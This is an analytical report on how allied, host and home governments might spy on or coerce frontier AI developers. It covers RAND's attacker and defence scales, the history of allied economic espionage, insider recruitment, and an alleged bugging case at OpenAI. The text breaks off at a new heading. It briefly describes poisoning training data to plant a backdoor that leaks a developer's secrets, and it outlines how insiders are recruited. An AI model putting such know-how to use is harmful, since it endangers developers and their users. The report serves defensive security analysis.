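# Friendly and Home Governments as Attackers of Frontier AI Developers

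## Who counts as a friendly attacker, and what an AI developer has to protect

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Governments have economic and military reasons to want what these companies know and have built, and have long used spies and hackers to get such things. Security plans for AI developers focus mostly on China, and to a lesser degree on Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the intelligence services of allied and partner countries collect secrets too, and a developer's own government has means of reaching the company that no foreign service has. This report calls both of them friendly attackers, where "friendly" describes relations between states and not how a state treats another country's companies or its own.

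### Three governments in different positions

A friendly foreign government is a treaty ally or close partner of the country where the developer is based. It has no authority over the company's headquarters, offices or main computers, which are in another country, so it has to work through people, networks or suppliers. American prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer planted a listening device in a company conference room and was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him for a new Saudi AI initiative (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the motive is easy to understand, because a rich, ambitious country wants an AI industry sooner than it could build one itself.

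The home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based, can use legal powers instead of spying. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, and the company argued that it had no choice but to switch the models off for everybody. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, as ABC News reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Nothing in these accounts suggests that the government took any secrets from Anthropic, but a directive from one department led a leading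 developer to withdraw its newest products from every customer. A home government's motive also differs from a foreign government's. It has little need to catch up with its own industry, and is more likely to want a say in who uses the models, or to want to use them itself.

A host government is the government of a foreign country where a developer keeps models or data centres. It has legal authority over whatever the developer keeps there, though not over the headquarters, and its police can physically reach the building. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists direct physical access, armed break-in and even military takeover among the ways to steal a model. A host could seize a data centre without sending soldiers across a border, as a distant government would have to. The June order also suggests a motive that hosts in particular might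 have. A country whose ministries and hospitals relied on an American model would have had good reason that weekend to want a copy that Washington could not switch off.

One country can hold several of these positions at once. The United States is the home government of OpenAI. For a developer in Paris, it is a friendly foreign government, and also a host government if the developer rents computers in Virginia.

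### What counts as an attack

A workable definition is that a government attacks a developer when it obtains or alters the developer's assets covertly, or by compulsion that the developer cannot effectively contest. Covert attacks include bribing an employee, tapping a line and tampering with software. Compulsion counts if the company must obey an order before any court can review it, is forbidden to discuss the order, or faces a threat to ruin it over an unrelated matter if it refuses a demand. The definition excludes published regulations, subpoenas that the company's lawyers can fight in open court, and contracts that the company was free to refuse. The June 2026 order was not an attack under this definition, because the Commerce Department neither obtained nor altered any of Anthropic's assets. It would have been an attack if the government had instead demanded a copy of the models, immediately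 and in secret.

Many people would reject the second half of that definition because a lawful order is not theft, and American statutes distinguish the two. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the benefit of "any foreign government", including an ally, with up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million for an individual. But the same chapter does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by an American governmental body. The *Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, the country's main law against hacking, similarly exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. Neither exemption covers an American agency that acts without legal authority. If a British officer and a legally authorised American one copied the same file by the same method, these laws would prohibit only the British officer's copying. A legal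 critic can fairly object that calling a lawful order an attack treats the law as an enemy, when a legislature might have excellent reasons for letting the state inspect a dangerous technology.

Network engineers take a different view. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, recorded its consensus in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Farrell and Tschofenig (2014). They define an attack as any behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating without their agreement, and add that the word "implies nothing about the motivation of the actor mounting the attack". They argue that police, spies and criminals use the same techniques to listen in, and that a communications protocol cannot distinguish between them. A designer who leaves an opening for benevolent listeners therefore leaves it for malicious ones too.

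This seems right about covert methods. It applies less well to legal orders, because the developer knows who sent them. Farrell and Tschofenig were also writing about indiscriminate mass surveillance, and they left the legal and political side of the problem out of scope. The case for counting some orders as attacks therefore has to rest on their consequences. Once a government has a copy of a model, the developer can no longer limit what anyone does with that copy or protect it from later theft, whether the government obtained it by court order or by stealth. Secrecy also removes the usual remedies for a bad order, such as public argument. The definition describes what happens to the developer, so a government can meet it while doing something defensible.

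### What there is to take, or to change

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND calls them the crown jewels because they are the product of expensive computing power, training data and research. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which might be worked out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A government with its own copy could use the model without the developer's rules or monitoring, and could train it further for its own purposes. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them out easier to notice than the theft of a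 memo.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models, have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that some of the most important ones are small enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A microphone in a meeting room can therefore be worth planting, even though it could never capture a set of weights.

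Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but that model ages. A stolen technique has to be used in training first, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its further training. Anyone who had obtained it before publication could have made each of their later language models far more usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A training recipe is of little use, however, without the chips, data and engineers to follow it. A rich partner country that is building its own data centres therefore stands to gain a lot from one, while a poorer country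 might do better to trade it.

User data means the questions, documents and long private conversations that customers give a model, along with records of who those customers are. It does little to help a government build AI, but it is valuable as intelligence. It can reveal what a minister's staff are drafting, which firm is preparing a bid, or what someone has told only a chatbot. A home government might well want this data more than the weights, since it may be able to buy access to the model like any other customer.

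Developers also hold unreleased findings, such as test results on a model's dangerous abilities, plans for the next release, and flaws that a model has found in other people's software. Flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, called zero-days, are especially valuable because they have no fix, and a government that learns of one early can use it to break into computers far beyond the developer's own. RAND lists access to large numbers of zero-days as a separate attack method from the discovery of single ones. Zero-days can lose most of their value as soon as the maker ships a repair, so a government may want only a few weeks' head start.

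The last asset is the integrity of the model itself, meaning that it behaves as its developer trained it to. An attacker could compromise it by inserting a backdoor, a deliberately hidden weakness or behaviour that the attacker can exploit. If thousands of organisations use the model to write code or read documents, one backdoor could reach all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a backdoor aimed at the developer, in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the finished model collects or sends out the company's secrets when triggered. But they consider tampering only where it bears on secrecy, and the 2024 RAND study left it out of scope, so the measuring scale that comes from these two studies is designed for theft.

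### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew up two matching scales with their help. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, grades an attacking operation by the people, time, money and prior access available to it. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, grades a defence by the class of operation it can stop.

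| Operation | People and time | Budget, up to | Other advantages | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with some professional knowledge, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 likely stops it |
| OC2: professional but opportunistic | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 likely stops most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for an insider, authorised access instead | SL3 likely stops it |
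| OC4: standard operation by a leading state service | About 100 people, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 likely stops most |
| OC5: top-priority operation by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge, access built up over decades | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

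The grades apply to operations rather than countries, so the same intelligence service can run an OC3 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants the result. RAND estimates that the top states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states care about most. At the ceiling price, a hundred OC4 operations cost about as much as one OC5 operation. The real marginal cost is probably far lower, because a state reuses tools and access that it has already paid for. A developer could therefore face a hundred professionals for a year without being any government's top priority. RAND puts the operations of "many foreign intelligence agencies across the world" in OC4, and some of those agencies very likely belong to allies.

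The defender's security levels build on one another. At SL2 the developer keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, but has no real defence yet against insiders, people with authorised access who use it for someone else's purposes. SL3 adds a programme against insiders. At SL4 the developer isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND describes the higher levels more cautiously, and says only that an SL5 defence "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the operations in question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five levels to algorithmic insights, where the measures restrict staff much more. Their top level involves travel restrictions, no remote work on the protected insights, and living quarters on site. A company can also be at different levels for different assets, for example level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its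 insights.

The scale suits a friendly foreign government fairly well, since its spies have to recruit, hack and eavesdrop like any others. It suits host and home governments less well, because the grades measure the resources an attacker uses to get in, and a government with authority over the building or the company may only need to issue an order. RAND cautions that weights will be much harder to secure than its analysis implies if the developer's own country has intelligence services with a history of operating domestically.

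## Why governments spy on companies in friendly countries

Governments seldom explain why they spy on companies in friendly countries, so the fullest public account of their motives comes from a country they spied on, the United States. In February 1996, David Cooper, an associate director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, gave the Senate intelligence committee a written statement on economic spying by five American allies. The statement, *Economic Espionage: Information on Threat from U.S. Allies* (1996), draws on reports from the FBI and the intelligence agencies and on a classified government study from 1994. It calls the allies Countries A to E.

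### Five allies and their reasons

| Country | What it sought | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Classified military information and military technology | To build up its own arms industry, and to sell or trade secrets for money, alliances and other sources of weapons | Spies who used observation, theft and elicitation (drawing facts out of people in conversation) |
| B | Military technology, but not war plans | To make its own weapons and export them | Recruited agents and technical operations; its companies also bought American ones |
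| C | Military technology | Better weapons for its own forces and for export | An intelligence service that helped domestic firms, less actively than Country B's |
| D | Company data, aerospace and propulsion designs, some classified documents | Market share for its firms, whose government received much of what they learned | Private companies, since it had no official foreign intelligence service |
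| E | Economic intelligence | Cooper gave no motive | Plans for "semi-overt" collection, probably from official and business contacts; no sign of espionage against the United States |

Country B stole technology from the United States, its ally, because it considered it vital to make its own arms. Its own forces bought too few weapons to support its factories, so the factories had to export and compete with American manufacturers abroad. The stolen technology saved the cost of research and made the weapons better and easier to sell. The spying increased after the Cold War ended, because easing tensions with Moscow let Country B put more of its intelligence resources into acquiring American technology.

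Country A also traded away secrets, so a design that an American company lost to it might not stay there. American officials had no sign that Country E was spying on the United States, but it worried them because they expected technology that reached it to end up in countries to which the United States would not sell. Business interests often overrode the concerns of the small government staff responsible for industrial security in Country E.

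The evidence for these examples varies in strength. Cooper reported as fact that citizens of Country A had stolen technology for making artillery barrels, but wrote that its agents "allegedly" took the plans of a reconnaissance system. Country B's agents inside three American computer and electronics firms were "apparently" stealing for a struggling company at home. These are assessments by the victim country's own intelligence agencies, and most had not been tested in court.

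Cooper did not name the five countries. The Federation of American Scientists' online copy of his statement includes a note, labelled as rumour, that identifies Country A as Israel, B as France, C as Germany and D as Japan, with question marks for E. Some details fit, such as Japan's lack of a conventional foreign intelligence service at the time, but the identities remain an inference.

Later American reports also gave little detail about allies. The law required the annual reports of the National Counterintelligence Center, which coordinated the government's work against foreign spies, to cover the number and identity of governments engaged in industrial espionage. In 2011 its successor reported that allies and partners were using their broad access to American institutions to acquire sensitive economic and technological information, mostly through elicitation and other human methods. The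 report named China and Russia as offenders, but not the allies. A 2018 report on economic espionage in cyberspace again mentioned countries with close ties to the United States without naming them as culprits.

### What the spies' own laws allow

Some of America's allies have written economic purposes into their intelligence laws. In Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to act in the interests of the country's "economic well-being", as well as for national security and against serious crime. Parliament narrowed this in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which requires a warrant to intercept messages for economic reasons to have some relevance to national security too. France's internal security code lets the intelligence services use surveillance to defend and promote the country's major economic,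 industrial and scientific interests. Although neither law orders theft from American AI developers, a French officer who proposed it could cite a lawful purpose, and so could a British officer if the AI mattered to national security, as it surely would.

The United States has a published rule against commercial spying. President Barack Obama issued it in January 2014, seven months after the former contractor Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance began to appear. The *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), also known as Presidential Policy Directive 28, lets agencies collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and not to give American companies a competitive advantage. President Joe Biden repeated the rule almost word for word in Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States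 Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022). The rule protects foreign companies, such as a developer in Paris or London, from American spies, but it does not protect American developers.

The order still appears to be in force. It is one of the foundations of the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which companies send Europeans' personal data to America. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the framework had more than 3,700 participants and that officials on both sides were defending it. But the framework rests on what Lawfare calls "a revocable executive order", which a president can withdraw without asking Congress. The European Court of Justice might also strike the framework down, which would give Washington one less reason to keep the order. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions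 for EU-US Data Transfers*, the lawyers Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) see at least "a reasonable possibility" that the court will do so, partly because the US president can now dismiss members of a regulator whose independence the EU had relied on.

Even while it remains in force, the order leaves American agencies broad discretion. It bans them from taking trade secrets to help American business, but they may take the same secrets for a security reason. The 12 permitted objectives include protecting against cybersecurity threats created by foreign organisations, and assessing foreign organisations that pose even a "potential threat" to national security. Spying on a Paris developer whose model could find flaws in banking software would arguably serve both objectives. Agencies must still judge the collection necessary and proportionate, and consider less intrusive sources. But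 the president may add objectives, and may keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

Under another exception, in a footnote to Obama's directive, looking for trade or sanctions violations or "government influence or direction" did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. Both documents also cover only signals intelligence, so neither restricts an American officer who recruits a foreign company's engineer.

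### Bribes, Airbus and Petrobras

American officials claimed to follow a similar rule long before Obama wrote it down. At the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) on 23 February, the spokesman James Rubin said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had no authority to give intelligence to private firms. He was answering a question about ECHELON, a communications interception network that the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The British journalist Duncan Campbell had just written a report on it for the European Parliament.

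James Woolsey, who ran the CIA until 1995, was franker two weeks later. In *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies* (2000), a briefing for foreign journalists, he agreed that the United States had spied on European companies. He said that some secretly sold goods to countries under sanctions, such as Libya and Iraq, and that others hid sales of supercomputers or chemicals that could help make weapons of mass destruction. His main complaint was that European companies bribed foreign officials to win contracts. In a Wall Street Journal article that month, *Why We Spy on Our Allies* (2000), he added that most European technology "just isn't worth our stealing".

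Woolsey also said that when the spies discovered a bribe, they informed the State Department, and an ambassador or other senior official told the government awarding the contract that Washington knew. Sometimes an American bidder then won all or part of the contract without learning why. Woolsey did not call this industrial espionage, because nobody gave the American company any secrets. That distinction is fair as far as technology goes, but the European company still lost business because of American spying, sometimes to an American competitor. When a Brazilian journalist asked whether such intelligence might also help the American government in trade negotiations, Woolsey said he could not exclude it.

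The argument over ECHELON centred on two contracts that European companies lost to American ones. Airbus lost a Saudi order for airliners in 1994, worth $6 billion or $8 billion depending on the account, and the French electronics company Thomson-CSF lost a radar contract in Brazil. A committee of the European Parliament investigated and presented its findings in *Report on the existence of a global system* (Schmid, 2001). According to IT World Canada, the report listed the tapping of Airbus's lines among its examples but found that no case of industrial espionage through ECHELON "has been substantiated". *Parliament calls for a European surveillance system to be set up* (Agence Europe, 2001) reported that the Parliament adopted the report by 367 votes to 159.

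The public evidence for the bribes is no better than the evidence for the tapping. Telepolis pointed out in *Germany, UK breaching human rights with NSA spy link-up* that the US government had published no proof and brought no prosecutions. The stories about lost European contracts had come from the American press when the Clinton administration wanted credit for helping business. Woolsey's admission is therefore the best evidence that American agencies targeted European companies, though he was defending a policy he had once run. According to *CIA & NSA on ECHELON* (Schulzki Haddouti, 2000), his successor George Tenet contradicted him within weeks, telling Congress that the CIA had no interest in economic spying.

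Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, is a harder case for the American position. In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo showed NSA training slides, leaked by Snowden, that listed the company's private network among the agency's targets. The slides did not show what the NSA had taken, or why. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, replied that the United States collected economic and financial information, partly for early warning of financial crises, but did not steal trade secrets for American companies. Woolsey's reason might also have applied, since Brazilian prosecutors uncovered an enormous bribery scheme around Petrobras the following year, but Clapper did not offer it. It is unclear whether the rule Obama issued a few months after Clapper's reply would have protected Petrobras. Biden's version allows agencies to study any entity that a foreign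 government controls, if they do so to protect the national security of the United States or its allies.

### What exposure has cost

In 1995 France ordered five Americans to leave. According to *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, an opinion essay in The Christian Science Monitor, the French had caught American agents, most of them with diplomatic cover, paying French officials for information about how France sold its goods abroad. In a 2014 case that involved government secrets rather than a company's, German prosecutors arrested an employee of the country's foreign intelligence service on suspicion of spying for the Americans, and that July Germany told the senior CIA officer in Berlin to leave. Both countries kept working with American intelligence.

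Brazil's reaction to the Snowden leaks was more expensive. President Dilma Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington, and in December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in a deal worth about $4.5 billion. A Brazilian government source told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's bid, although officials publicly cited performance, cost and technology transfer.

Penalties like these probably deter little. Five years after the French expulsions, Woolsey said he hoped the United States was still spying on bribery. The United States responded even more mildly to spying by allies, at least in public. Officials believed several allies were stealing military technology but did not name them in an open statement to the Senate.

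Obama's directive is the best evidence on the other side. Its opening paragraphs list the damage that exposed surveillance can do, including "a potential loss of international trust in U.S. firms", so the leaks evidently had some effect on the written rules. Nobody can count the operations that governments have dropped for fear of discovery, either.

If an ally stole from a frontier AI developer, the United States could cut off the ally's access to American models, which might be a worse punishment than expelling its intelligence officers. This threat would matter most to countries that rely on those models, but they also have the most reason to want their own.

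### The motives applied to AI

Country B's reasoning also applies fairly well to AI. A government may consider AI vital to its security while its own developers have too few customers to pay for frontier research. Stolen methods would save those developers some of the cost. The withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed such governments how quickly a foreign supply can stop.

The comparison is weaker for exports. A stolen coating on a missile has no obvious sign of its origin, but if a company offered the public a model that ran on stolen weights, the original developer could prompt it and compare its answers with those of its own model. So a government would more likely keep stolen weights for its own ministries and pass stolen algorithmic insights to a domestic developer, which could plausibly claim to have developed them independently.

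Woolsey argued that American industry had no need to steal foreign technology because it was, by and large, the world leader. His argument implies that countries that are behind have good reason to steal, and in AI that would give almost all of America's allies a reason to spy on American companies.

His other two reasons for American restraint were practical, and both are weaker now. He thought analysts were too scarce to waste on the technology of friendly countries, but AI models can now do much of the sorting and reading. The other reason was that nobody could decide which companies counted as American, but a government that wanted to help its own AI industry would usually have only a handful of developers to choose from.

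Signals intelligence agencies have a further motive, largely unrelated to catching up in AI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

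Signals agencies seek findings like these because encryption is one of the main obstacles to reading the messages they intercept. An agency would want to know which algorithms are affected, what an attack requires and how much computing power it takes. The answers could be worth more to it than a copy of either company's latest model, and they might stay useful for longer than a zero-day. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means moving to different cryptography, which takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and some organisations will surely take longer. Depending on the weaknesses, an agency might also be able to read encrypted messages that it intercepted and stored years ago.

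If two companies found weaknesses separately, an agency with good mathematicians and good models might also find some without stealing the research, especially now that it knows there are weaknesses to find. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This makes the findings less valuable to steal, though theft would still save time, which matters a good deal in this case.

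The American government doesn't need to steal what the companies have already told it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December. Other governments learned from the announcements that the weaknesses exist, but they have to rely on Washington or the companies for the details. If a developer in Paris had made the discovery, the American government would be the one relying on others for the details. Its agencies could then try to obtain them under Executive Order 14086, which allows them to collect intelligence to improve their own "collection or operational capabilities" if this serves another permitted objective.

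### Why steal what an ally can buy?

Allies can pay for American AI, and American policy encourages them to. Saul Ewing's *Current Administration Executive Actions* lists a July 2025 order called "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum told agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. These policies treat allies as customers. For a ministry that wants to summarise documents or write software, a subscription costs far less than a spying operation and will not cause a scandal. This probably removes most allies' motive to spy most of the time.

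Being able to buy access to a model does not remove the motive that Cooper described. Close allies could buy many American weapons in the 1990s, but Countries B and C wanted technology to put into weapons of their own. A subscription gives a customer a model's answers but not its weights or the methods used to make it. The supplier or its government can also end the subscription. A country that wants a lasting AI industry might therefore buy access while also stealing methods.

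Allies could ask Washington for findings such as the December weaknesses instead of stealing them. Washington can choose how much to tell them, and it has long shared intelligence with the four countries that helped to run ECHELON. Campbell wrote in *COMINT Impact on International Trade* that the five partners systematically shared economic intelligence even during the Cold War, including intelligence about other allies. France and Germany are not in that group. Their services might be told less, or told later, and so would have more reason than Britain's to try to steal the companies' secrets.

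## Employees recruited or placed by friendly governments

A foreign intelligence service that can't buy a developer's methods or persuade the US government to share them may recruit one of the company's employees or place its own person there. Friendly governments have done both to American companies. An employee doesn't have to break in, and can both copy documents and explain them.

### How a service gains an insider

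Recruitment can take months. It begins with spotting, the search for people with the right access, which engineers make easy by listing their employers and projects on LinkedIn. The service then works out what a candidate wants or fears, and someone approaches them, perhaps at a conference or with an offer of consulting work. That person may appeal to money, career, or loyalty to a country or cause. Early requests are often small and harmless, so that the candidate gets used to helping and being paid. Tasking, when the service asks for particular information, comes later. A careful service also plans the recruit's departure, ideally to a country that will not send them back.

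RAND pointed out in its 2024 study that people can be recruited without knowing who is recruiting them. An intelligence officer can pose as a headhunter or an investor, or hire a real one. An engineer who would never knowingly help a foreign government might give away some algorithmic insights in a well-paid, hour-long conversation with a market research firm, and never learn who the firm's client was.

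Saudi Arabia's operation inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015 included most of these stages. Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. He met an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, the future crown prince, in London in December 2014. The aide gave him a watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. Abouammo soon looked up the private details of an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family. The aide paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of one of Abouammo's relatives, and later sent another $100,000.

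Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter, did not need users' personal data for his work. Prosecutors allege that a go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, introduced him to the same aide, whom Alzabarah met in Washington in May 2015. He allegedly began looking up accounts within days and looked up more than 6,000 over the next six months. The criminal complaint suggests that he was hoping for a good job at home. Twitter confronted him that December, suspended him and escorted him out. He flew to Saudi Arabia with his family the next day.

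The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) charged all three men with acting as Saudi agents without notifying the U.S. government, and believed that Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia. Only Abouammo has stood trial, so the case against Alzabarah has not been tested in court. The Department also accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about the payments (*United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*). A San Francisco jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, among other offences, and a judge initially sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

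### The recording device at OpenAI

The only public case of this kind at a frontier AI developer also involves a Saudi citizen, but its connection to the Saudi government is much less clear. Abdulrahman Alfozan came to the United States in 2011 to study computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has been a permanent resident since 2020. He spent five years at Meta, founded a startup and joined OpenAI in July 2025, according to *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026). That year he also became a partner in RAED Ventures, a Saudi venture capital firm.

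On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder hidden with toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September. Its contents were encrypted, and the company told Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, that the device was sophisticated and built to evade detection.

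Prosecutors say that security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October, after OpenAI had removed the recorder, he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag elsewhere in the building the same day and found a similar recorder with Alfozan's wallet and identity card.

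Much of the alleged preparation involved AI. Prosecutors claim that Alfozan asked a workplace AI assistant about room capacities, calendars and where executives met. They also claim that he used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a recorder that would start when people spoke, allow live listening and encrypt what it stored. An internal assistant that can answer questions about every room and calendar is useful to a spy, although prosecutors are using Alfozan's questions as evidence.

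The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and does not require prosecutors to prove that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign government.

#### What prosecutors say about Saudi Arabia

The evidence of a Saudi connection comes mainly from a memo prosecutors filed on 18 October, arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail before trial. They wrote that he had been in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal wanted him to join a new Saudi AI initiative and told him in May that "Saudi needs you more then the US!". Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors took as agreement. According to ABC News, the royal also asked when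 he would leave OpenAI, and he answered that he would wait until his stock vested and he fully owned the shares.

Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. Investigators found a list called "Riyadh tasks", with entries for an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. Prosecutors allege that after his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country. ABC News reported that his wife left on a flight allegedly paid for by the Saudi government. But lawyers on both sides said she left earlier on another flight, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

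According to reports of the October memo, prosecutors did not allege that Saudi Arabia directed the recording. They wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects or to help a foreign government, "or both". Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) also notes that the criminal complaint does not allege spying. When the government announced the arrest, however, the local US attorney, Craig Missakian, spoke of prosecuting people "who seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint", although the charge was illegal recording.

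If the prosecutors' account is accurate, somebody in Saudi Arabia had spotted Alfozan, approached him and appealed to his career and his loyalty, and he was getting ready to leave. The account doesn't show tasking, meaning that anyone instructed him to spy. Without that, the messages are also consistent with ordinary recruitment by a country that is investing heavily in AI and would want its engineers back. An engineer planning that move might have bugged his employer on his own initiative, to be worth more when he arrived. That would still be bad for OpenAI and might benefit a Saudi company, but it would not be a Saudi intelligence operation.

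#### What may have left the company

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not mention conversations, which the device was intended for. OpenAI and the FBI said at the time that they had found no evidence of a leak.

In November prosecutors said that Alfozan had recordings of dozens of OpenAI meetings, many of which might contain trade secrets. The subjects included customers, AI safety and a briefing for a foreign government, according to Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the New York Times and Bloomberg. Prosecutors also accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential documents, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). The recorder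 behind the television was in place for only about two days, so most of these recordings presumably came from somewhere else. Prosecutors were still investigating what he had done with the recordings.

#### The defence and the fight over bail

William Pernik, Alfozan's first lawyer, called the allegations "wholly out of character". He said the flight had been paid for before the arrest and the search had surprised his client. He also pointed out that prosecutors had charged Alfozan under a general recording law, not with sharing trade secrets.

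At a hearing on 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan to stay in jail because he might flee. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. Tse asked whether the offer would hold at $10 million and said it looked like a "blank check", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The consulate's offer is poor evidence that Alfozan was an agent, because Saudi officials have helped to pay bail for students accused of ordinary crimes in the United States. The Oregonian found in 2019 that several of those students had then disappeared before trial, which is a good reason to worry that Alfozan might flee.

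Alfozan's new lawyer, David Rizk, asked for his release again in November, writing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that Rizk had assumed without support that their investigation was complete. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports both arguments, relying on CNBC.

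On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan had to provide half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He also had to wear an ankle monitor and remain in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Tse was deciding whether Alfozan could safely await trial at home, so the remark was a comment on the government's evidence so far, not a verdict.

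The next day, prosecutors moved to reverse the decision, arguing that Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to leave. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a federal judge would hear the motion on 3 December.

OpenAI handled its suspect more cautiously than Twitter had handled Alzabarah. It suspended Alfozan's network access, took his equipment and placed him on leave, but agreed with the FBI on when to dismiss him, and the FBI arrested him three days before his flight. The arrangement left him able to enter the conference room on 5 October, five days after OpenAI had found the recorder. Without the search on 30 September, he might have been in Riyadh two weeks later with nobody looking for him.

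### Recruits in foreign offices and guests at headquarters

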